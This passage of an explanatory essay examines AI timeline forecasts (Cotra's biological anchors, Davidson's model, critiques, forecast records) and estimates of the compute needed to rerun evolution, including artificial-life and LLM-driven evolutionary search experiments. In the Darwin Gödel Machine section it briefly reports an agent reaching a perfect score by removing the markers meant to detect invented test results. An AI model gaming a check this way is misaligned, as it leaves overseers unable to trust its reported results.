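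Actual training runs have kept up with the corrected rate. Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same training would have taken about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. By that estimate, developers have passed the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor by a factor of about ten without producing an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They are still almost three orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor.

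### Davidson's version

Cotra treated growth in hardware and algorithms as steady. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, made both depend on how much research people and machines do. In this model, AI systems speed up progress as they become able to do part of that research, and companies spend more on improving the systems as they become more valuable.

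To model this, Davidson needed to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to one that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000. He thought the gap could be small because a human brain has only about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and training a network three times as large takes only about ten times the computation. But machines have always been much better at some tasks than at others, so the gap could also be large. He estimated that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that did not bring them close to automating the rest.

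His median requirement for doing all the tasks was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, above the halfway point of Cotra's anchors. Even so, feedback from automated research brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

With Crox's corrections, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. The version that Crox updated gave 2040. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, which is only about half of the change, although Alexander attributes the change to the growth rates. The rest came from reducing the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox got the lower figure by assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and extrapolating from there. That percentage is hard to measure, so the 2030 date is less certain than the correction to algorithmic progress.

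### What became of the objections

Chalmers was half right in 2010 when he rejected hardware extrapolation because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them. But algorithms have since improved so quickly that they account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Software did limit progress, but researchers could improve it at a fairly steady and measurable rate. Chalmers's date is still open, since he said only that human-level AI before 2040 would surprise him.

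The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in a 2021 essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can.) He argued that the brain and evolution reveal little about what an AI needs, and that some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant before the predicted date. Similarly, no amount of money could have bought an airplane in 1900, but factories were building them by 1920. Yudkowsky had himself used hardware trends in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, an argument he later abandoned, according to Chalmers.

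Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was directed at assumptions Cotra had not made. She had estimated when one brute-force route to AI would become affordable, without claiming that AI would arrive by that route. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date, with AI coming sooner if people find a better approach first.

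Yudkowsky's view of when AI would arrive was closer than Cotra's. He thought it would come well before the 2050s, and *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier essay on the dispute, mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Cotra has so far been closer about what would drive progress, which has come from larger training runs and steadily improving algorithms. Alexander regards reasoning models as a minor exception, which seems too dismissive. Progress on Epoch AI's index became more than twice as fast when they appeared, and Cotra's model had no term for computation used while a model is answering. But reasoning models are still large neural networks trained in much the same way, so they fall well short of the new approach Yudkowsky had in mind.

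The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford any requirement, however absurd. Since 2020, however, spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year, the efficiency of algorithms threefold and price-performance 1.49-fold, so cheaper chips have supplied only about a seventh of the growth in effective compute. The objection is stronger against the later dates, because spending cannot keep rising at this rate for decades. Forecasts that put the requirement at 10^37 FLOP or more therefore do depend on chips improving for a long time. Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, which turned out to be the more important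 criticism.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used a wide range of probabilities for the requirement but a single fixed value for the rate at which prices fall and algorithms improve. The model was therefore overconfident. In the table of growth rates above, the date ranges from 2032 to 2050 even though the requirement stays the same. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimates, and using a range of values for algorithmic progress would have made those dates look much more likely. With two more years of data than Cotra had, Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

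### How forecasts have done

People may not believe such a model's result even when they supply the inputs. In a forecasting tournament on existential risks, "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting world events, estimated future computing prices and spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that these estimates, combined with Cotra's estimate of the computation required, give about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly for that probability, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The superforecasters may have doubted that computation was the main constraint, or relied on a general sense that dramatic events are rare.

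Cautious forecasts have done badly since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI agents to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and agents did so in April.

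Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

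Todd said he had underestimated progress because of two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the early part of the curve. A model that improves from 2% to 4% on a test has doubled its score, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

Todd's results cover a short period in which progress happened to be fast, and many come from tests with clear right answers, where AI has improved most. On the wider economy, Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. His median forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 looks too high, although the superforecasters' figure of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic had proved too low by July.

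Over longer periods the record is worse. Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% accurate in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower. He also expected faster economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one at the start of the housing bubble and the other during the recovery from the pandemic.

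*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) discusses the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. Adams turned this into a "Law of Acceleration", extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over the future of AI are likewise mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, which technical expertise cannot settle. This criticism fits Adams well, since nothing connected tons of coal to thought, but it fits Cotra less well. Her model had separate inputs, and within five years other people could measure them, find the bad one and replace it.

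A more basic doubt is whether anyone can forecast an invention without knowing how to make it. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless, because nobody can specify the operations that would produce it. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) objects that this argument would rule out forecasting any new technology. The way current models are developed also weakens the argument. Developers predicted from scaling laws that larger models would do better at their training task, without specifying the operations by which the models solve mathematical problems.

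### Whether demand will keep up

Computation might also bring ability without bringing the enormous economic change that would pay for more computation. In October 2026 the economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The essay is mostly a reposted review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, and its central argument, set out in the original *Singularity draft review* (2005), concerns the elasticity of demand for computation. This is the percentage by which people buy more computation when its price falls by 1%. With elasticity ε, total spending changes with the price p as

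spending ∝ p^(1 − ε)

If the price of computing halves and the elasticity ε is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more in total. If ε is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. When ε is above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and the economy could eventually grow as fast as computing does. When ε is below 1, computing becomes nearly free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. For decades the elasticity had been close to 1. Quiggin suggested that this may be because many problems are like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation.

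That description fits scaling laws rather well, but it does not show that the gains will be too small to matter. Cutting the error by 11% at a time has taken language models from barely coherent paragraphs to research mathematics. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, from late November 2026, Quiggin allows that AI may radically transform coding and mathematics while leaving most other activities alone. In that case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centers and the building boom would stop. He finds this outcome "a bit more plausible" than AI taking over the economy, but does not think anyone can be sure.

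If Quiggin is right, spending, the fastest-growing input to these models, is about to stop growing. Even then, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year if price-performance kept growing 1.49-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. That is faster than the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and Davidson expected during a boom. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need large amounts of computing power to test their ideas.

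## Evolving intelligence on computers

Developers can train a neural network only after somebody has found a suitable design. Some forecasters think a blind search could find one even if theory and neuroscience never do. Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it works, so a fast enough computer might repeat the process and get a similar result. If that is right, the computation needed to repeat evolution is an upper limit on what human-level AI requires, and forecasters can estimate when people will be able to afford it.

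### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that imitates natural selection. To evolve a program that steers a simulated robot, for example, a computer could follow these steps:

1. It writes 1,000 short programs at random.
2. It runs each program and scores it by how far the robot gets before hitting something. This is the fitness test.
3. It deletes the 900 programs with the lowest scores. This is selection.
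4. It refills the population with altered copies of the remaining 100. Some copies contain random changes, called mutations, and others combine parts of two programs.
5. It goes back to step 2 and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of generations.

Researchers usually call the method a genetic algorithm when each design is a string of symbols, like DNA. The method doesn't require anyone to understand why the surviving programs work.

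Selection can be vastly faster than guessing, but only if the fitness test rewards partial success. Suppose the design is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and only one string is right. Guessing would take about 2^100, or 10^30, tries. Now suppose the score is the number of correct digits, and the computer changes one random digit at a time, keeping the change if the score rises. When k digits are still wrong, a change fixes one of them with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k tries on average. Starting with 50 wrong digits, the whole search takes

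100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1 ≈ 450 tries

If every wrong string scored zero, selection could not favor the closer ones, and the search would again take about 10^30 tries.

Natural selection must have had partial successes to build on too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, which allows around 10^1,800,000,000 different sequences. Evolution could never have found a working one purely by chance, so our ancestors must have followed a long path of small improvements. Such paths may be common, or Earth may have been lucky to have one. The estimates below assume that luck was not important.

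### Two arguments from evolution

In 1976, Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy objects could fly before anyone built an airplane, and animals similarly show that matter can think. In 2010, Chalmers defended the equivalence premise by appealing to brain emulation and, as a second defense, to evolution. Shulman and Bostrom noticed that reasoning from evolution can lead to two different arguments.

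The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution only as evidence that the task is manageable. If a blind process could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This inference also requires a premise about how good engineers are, which evolution doesn't support. Someone who is confident enough in engineers doesn't need the appeal to evolution.

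The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies less on human ingenuity. Its premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, within a human lifetime, as much selection as nature did over hundreds of millions of years. That claim is about computing power, so a calculation can check it.

### The calculation of 2012

Shulman and Bostrom first decided which parts of evolution a computer would have to repeat. Bacteria and similar organisms number about 5 × 10^30 today, but much of their evolution went into the chemistry of cells, which engineers can skip because computers run on electricity. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. The calculation counts neurons rather than animals because the fitness test, usually the step of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computing power, would probably mean simulating each creature's brain as it develops, learns and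 thinks.

There are about 10^19 insects. A fruit fly has 10^5 neurons and a honeybee almost 10^6, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so giving every insect as many as a fruit fly is generous. That makes 10^24 neurons, and the paper allows ten times as many to cover all other animals:

10^19 × 10^5 × 10 = 10^25 neurons

Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with under 10^11 neurons each. Together they had at most 10^18 neurons, a ten-millionth of the total, so this simulation uses nearly all its computing power on creatures that are not our ancestors.

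To fit a billion years into one year, the computer has to run 10^9 times faster than life. If simulating one neuron in real time takes c FLOP/s, the machine needs

10^25 × 10^9 × c = 10^34 × c FLOP/s

The paper takes its values of c from Sandberg and Bostrom's work on brain emulation.

| How the computer models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient programs for groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 |
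| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neurons with many compartments | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 |

The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too low for the stated inputs. The lower figure would require simulating a neuron with one operation every thousand seconds. Subtracting the saving from group-level programs twice would produce exactly this error.

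The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, which was 15 orders of magnitude below the low end of the published range and 28 below the high end. Ordinary computers became ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing even the smaller gap would take a century, and the paper concluded that a century of Moore's law would not be enough.

### The gap in late 2026

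The largest AI data center, Colossus 2, has a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. That is five orders of magnitude more than the K computer had 14 years earlier. At a rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, the gain would have been only two. Lower-precision arithmetic and higher spending explain part of the gain. Still, the published gap has shrunk to between 10 and 23 orders of magnitude.

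How long the rest would take depends on which of Epoch AI's growth rates one extends.

| Speed needed | Orders of magnitude missing | Years at 0.40 orders a year | Years at 0.17 orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP/s, published lower end | 9.8 | 25 | 58 |
| 10^34 FLOP/s, corrected lower end | 12.8 | 32 | 75 |
| 10^44 FLOP/s, upper end | 22.8 | 57 | 134 |

The faster rate, 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, is the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Using it here assumes that the largest site grows as fast as sales do, and that buyers keep raising their spending. This is reasonable for now, since Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 0.4 orders of magnitude more than Colossus 2. The slower rate is the improvement in performance per dollar. Using it assumes that nobody ever spends more on a single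 site than Colossus 2 cost.

Neither rate could plausibly last long enough. At the faster rate, higher spending supplies 0.23 of the 0.40 orders of magnitude gained each year, so after 25 years the chips for one site would cost several quadrillion dollars, more than fifty times the world's current annual output. The slower rate avoids that problem, but it requires a dollar to buy nearly 10^10 times as much computing as it does today. The price of electricity would limit ordinary chips to about 2,200 times the H100's computing per dollar. Even the shortest times in the table therefore depend on a far larger economy or a new kind of computer.

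### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra did a similar calculation in 2020 for the evolution anchor, one of the six estimates in her forecast. It has two factors. The earliest animals with neurons lived around 6 × 10^8 years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. For the amount of computation going on at any one time, she used nematodes, the phylum of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. There are between 10^20 and 10^22 of them alive today. Taking the middle value, and 10,000 FLOP/s for a nervous system with about 7,500 synapses, gives

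10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s

and for the whole period

10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

She chose worms because most of our ancestors were tiny, and because the number of worms has probably stayed much the same. The world's 7 billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would contribute about as much computation as worms today, but for nearly all of evolutionary history there were far fewer humans or none.

This figure is a total, while the 2012 paper gives speeds, so the two are not directly comparable. A year has 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so performing 10^41 operations in one year takes about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s. That is close to the corrected lower end of the 2012 range, although the two calculations count different animals. Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, at roughly 33 FLOP/s each, whereas Shulman and Bostrom counted 10^25 neurons at a minimum of 1 FLOP/s each. The match shows mainly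 that both estimates assumed a model of the neuron that needs very little computation. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s per worm, Cotra's total would rise to 4 × 10^45 operations.

Colossus 2 would need two trillion years, about 150 times the age of the universe, to perform 10^41 operations. Even at the estimated efficiency ceiling for ordinary chips, 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, the run would use 3.4 × 10^26 joules. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight in a year, so the run would use 86 years' worth.

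Cotra did not expect anyone to do this. She used the anchor as a generous estimate of the computation training might require, and gave about a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough, even with the algorithms of 2020. This was partly because AI systems had already achieved much with far less. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution at 10^25 FLOP/s. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

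The same comparison is more striking for Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. But these systems had help that early animals lacked. AlphaStar began by imitating human players, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Part of their apparent efficiency therefore comes from human brains, which evolution produced.

### Simulating the world as well as the brains

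A simulation of evolution has to include the environment as well as neurons, because neurons respond to what happens around them. Sempere (2022) raised this objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, drawing a comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, whose training required a simulated board as well as a network. He was inclined to accept that repeating evolution would probably produce human-level intelligence, so he cared whether the estimate of the computation required was right. He could not say how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. His examples ranged from Minecraft, which needs a computer of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

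Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated how much computation such worlds would add. Running the hardware for one Minecraft world for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a 2000s-era supercomputer simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

One Minecraft world is hardly enough for 10^21 worms, however. If every worm needed its own world, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and the environments would need millions of times more computation than the brains. A shared world would need much less. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^14 square meters, so a simulation could use 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each square meter, a few percent of what Minecraft's hardware provides, before the environment needed as much computation as Cotra's worms. The computation required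 for the environment therefore depends on whether intelligence can evolve in a coarse world with many inhabitants, and nobody has shown that it can or can't.

Shulman and Bostrom had expected this objection and thought simple environments might be enough. AI programs often learn in abstract worlds such as games or systems of mathematical proof. An artificial world could also reward abstract reasoning directly, while much of natural selection acted on traits such as sharp eyesight and quick reflexes. Testing a creature's abilities might also take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. They thought a close copy of nature was unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. They also rejected saving computation by giving the creatures robot bodies in the real world. Robots can't live a billion times faster than animals, so important stages of evolution might take millions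 of years.

Another critique, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger called Meandering Moose, estimates the computation needed to simulate the whole planet. It treats every molecule as potentially relevant because selection acts on DNA. In Ahuja and Schmidt's reconstruction, the estimate multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million to account for other life and the environment, and by one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^60 FLOP. The factor of a million has no clear basis, and one operation per atom per second is far too few to simulate chemistry. On the other hand, hardly any of those atoms can have mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

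Ege Erdil started from energy instead. The 4 × 10^24 joules that the Earth takes in each year could pay for at most 10^47 bit erasures by Landauer's principle, if the computer were as cold as outer space, about 3 kelvin. He then reduced this in four steps:

- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than that, which removes two orders of magnitude.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three.
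- Real systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, which removes four or five.
- Most of the energy does nothing for evolution, which removes two or three.

This leaves roughly 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the energy efficiency of the human brain and body, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 respectively. They offered the lower figure as an upper bound that improves slightly on Cotra's estimate. However, the bound holds only if a very small share of the energy from sunlight went into relevant processing. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 operations from a joule, so 6 × 10^40 operations correspond to about 10^27 joules, less than a millionth of the sunlight the Earth has absorbed in a billion years.

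| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | Computation in animals' nervous systems | 10^41 |
| Erdil | Energy, starting from Landauer's minimum | 10^45 |
| Cotra's estimate with Erdil's allowance for luck | Failed attempts on other planets | up to 10^47 |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

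The energy estimates have the same weakness as the energy limits on brain computation. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

An evolutionary algorithm searches only the designs its programmers allow. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains general intelligence and is also practical to search, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Biological brains have tangled feedback loops and rewire themselves during life, and a fixed network with adjustable parameters may leave out whatever matters. If so, 10^41 FLOP would not be a safe upper limit, because a huge search among the wrong designs can still fail.

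### How much of evolution was waste

All these estimates assume that the computer repeats what nature did, including its mistakes. Natural selection was never trying to produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which an engineer could do better:

- A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before learning pays off.
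- Much selection goes into other traits, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Populations get stuck with designs that are better than any slight variation but far from the best. An engineer could notice this and change the test, or set a graded series of harder problems.
- The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and nature learns nothing from one mutation about the likely effects of similar ones.

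Cotra adds that nature's populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test, since a clever animal can easily die by accident. She still left her estimate at 10^41 because she thought she might have undercounted elsewhere, for example by ignoring the forerunners of neurons, and she treated the two errors as roughly cancelling.

Ordinary neural network training avoids much of this waste because it calculates how to adjust every parameter at once, whereas a fitness test returns a single score for a whole creature. Getting the same information for GPT-3 by changing one parameter at a time would take 175 billion separate runs. This exaggerates the difference, since an evolutionary algorithm doesn't test parameters one by one, but it explains why developers seldom evolve the parameters of large networks. For similar reasons, Hobbhahn thought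 the evolution anchor deserved a weight of only 3% instead of 10%.

Nobody knows how large these savings are in total. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that they could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", which reflects uncertainty more than it gives an estimate. The table applies each figure to the corrected 2012 range.

| Orders of magnitude saved | Speed needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10^29–10^39 FLOP/s |
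| 10 | 10^24–10^34 FLOP/s |
| 25 | 10^9–10^19 FLOP/s |

With savings of 5 or 10 orders of magnitude, Colossus 2 could not complete the project even under the least demanding assumptions. With savings of 25 orders, about 10,000 H100s could complete it under the most demanding assumptions, and an ordinary home computer from around 2000 would have been fast enough under the least demanding ones. Savings that large combined with the least demanding assumptions are hard to believe, but the combination has not quite been refuted, because hardly anyone has spent a year evolving programs against a good test of general intelligence.

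The uncertainty about waste is thus about as large as the gap that cutting waste is supposed to close. Unless someone can narrow this uncertainty, the argument from evolutionary algorithms gives no usable date. The most direct way to narrow it would be to run evolution on a computer and see how far it gets.

### What has evolved in computers so far

Thomas Ray built the best-known early experiment, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote a small self-copying program and ran it on a simulated computer, where its copies competed for memory and processing time and mutated through random errors. The programs soon diversified, and according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), some became parasites and others cooperated. The parasites were shorter programs that used their neighbors' copying instructions to reproduce.

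Avida, a successor from the 1990s, added explicit rewards. A program that performs a useful calculation gets more processing time, so it can copy itself faster. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to test whether complex abilities can evolve from simple ones. They rewarded nine logical operations, the hardest of which was to compare two numbers digit by digit and report which digits match. Programs that could do this evolved in 23 of 50 populations. They then ran another 50 populations with no reward for the simpler operations, and none of those succeeded, because selection needed partial successes to build on, as it did with the string of 100 digits.

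In both systems a person wrote the first replicator. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replicators would appear without anyone writing one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each and treated the strings as programs in a very simple language called BFF. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, including some that copy a byte from one place to another. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result, and separated them again. While running, the combined program could overwrite either string or both. The experiment had no fitness test and set no goal for the strings.

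Little happened at first, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself over its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over the soup. Labeling each of the 8 million original bytes made it possible to trace one such takeover. About 3 million labels survived in the long run when no replicator appeared, but when one did, most of them suddenly disappeared because nearly every string then descended from the same few bytes. One replicator copied itself in reverse, which still worked because it read the same forward and backward.

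Self-replicating programs also arose in the team's experiments with other languages, including the machine code of the Zilog Z80, a 1970s processor. They have not appeared in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, whose shortest known replicators are much longer. A simple explanation is that longer replicators are much less likely to form by chance.

The 2024 paper attributed most of the replicators to programs rewriting one another. Two years later, some of the same researchers found that this rewriting was not necessary. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects a replicator as soon as it forms. The test runs a program against random noise for five generations in several parallel trials and checks how many of its bytes persist. This let them compare the soup with plain random sampling.

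| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| The soup, with programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially helpful value added | 94,000 |

The helpful value was 64, the length of a program, which makes it easier for the copying instructions to start at the right place. Random sampling with these two hints did about fifty times better than the soup. But the soup mattered for the next step, because a replicator can spread only if programs interact.

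Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators grew step by step out of smaller copied fragments, as complex organisms develop from simpler ones. They limited how many stages of combining fragments the program allowed. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but could no longer take over. The researchers still believe that recombination is powerful in biology, but they don't think BFF models it well, and they call finding a good model an open problem.

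The waste in a blind search has rarely been measured. In BFF, two pieces of human advice about which bytes to use cut the number of trials 300-fold compared with uniform sampling, or by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. It would be rash to extend that result to intelligence, because a program of only four bytes can copy in BFF and the researchers already knew what a replicator looks like. Nobody has comparable advice about what a mind needs.

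None of these experiments has come near the ability of even a simple animal. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's dynamics as interesting but limited, and in an earlier system called Coreworld, random mutations eventually wiped out a relatively complex replicator that researchers had introduced. The experiments were also tiny compared with the evolution anchor of 10^41 operations. If every string in the BFF soup takes part once per round, 16,000 rounds take at most about 10^13 steps. The experiments' failure to produce intelligence is therefore no evidence that a full-scale run would fail. Some did produce replicators, but we can infer little from that about the much longer path from replicators to brains.

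### Evolution with a language model in the loop

The most useful evolutionary searches since 2025 no longer rely on random mutations. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model writes the mutations, which are edits that an informed programmer might have suggested. The system keeps a collection of programs with their scores and gives the model a few of the better ones to improve on. It then tests each new program automatically and adds it to the collection if it scores well.

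AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in a fifth.

Researchers from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine the same month. It evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model tools and instructions. The system chooses an agent from an archive, has it rewrite the program around its model, and tests the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. Progress was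 slower when the researchers kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, so maintaining a varied population helped. But the agents sometimes cheated. In one experiment meant to stop an agent from inventing test results, a version earned a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them.

Later systems search more efficiently. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (September 2025) found a new best arrangement of 26 circles in a square after trying only about 150 programs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (October 2025) selects agents to modify by how well their descendants perform, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants.

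A search that succeeds after 150 trials is weak evidence that most of blind evolution's work was waste, because the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of human-written code and mathematics before the search began. A fair count of that work would include the model's training and the evolution of the people who wrote the text. People also supplied the problems and the tests, which give exact scores within seconds or hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine left the language model's parameters unchanged, so it improved the tools around a mind-like system without evolving the system itself.

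These results support the argument from problem difficulty, in which engineers can use any method that works, and Shulman and Bostrom's expectation that people could avoid nature's useless mutations. To support the argument from evolutionary algorithms, a population would have to start as random code and develop a general ability to solve problems. The closest result so far is in Avida, where programs evolved the ability to compare two numbers, but a person wrote the first program.

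## Whether human evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce

The argument from problem difficulty takes evolution only as evidence that intelligence is within engineers' reach, so it does not require anyone to rerun evolution. Chalmers stated it in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

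It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries. Chalmers added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to meet the objection that evolution might have had supernatural help or enormous luck. This change makes premise 2 easier to accept, and anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky has to reject premise 1. Chalmers still found premise 1 plausible but gave no separate reason to think the luck was small. Moravec (1976) went further in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, claiming that designing an equal of anything that evolved naturally is "not an impossibly difficult task".

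Shulman and Bostrom divided the reasoning into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They accepted step 1 and were willing to grant step 4. Most of the dispute is about step 2.

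### What every civilization would observe

Shulman and Bostrom compared two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In "Hard Intelligence", there is no smooth path, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent beings.

In both scenarios, every civilization will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some circumstances contain observers. We therefore may not be able to infer from our own existence which scenario is true.

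Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses the sonar of bats and dolphins to illustrate the problem. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it on ours is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because intelligent observers would find it on their own planet however hard it was to evolve.

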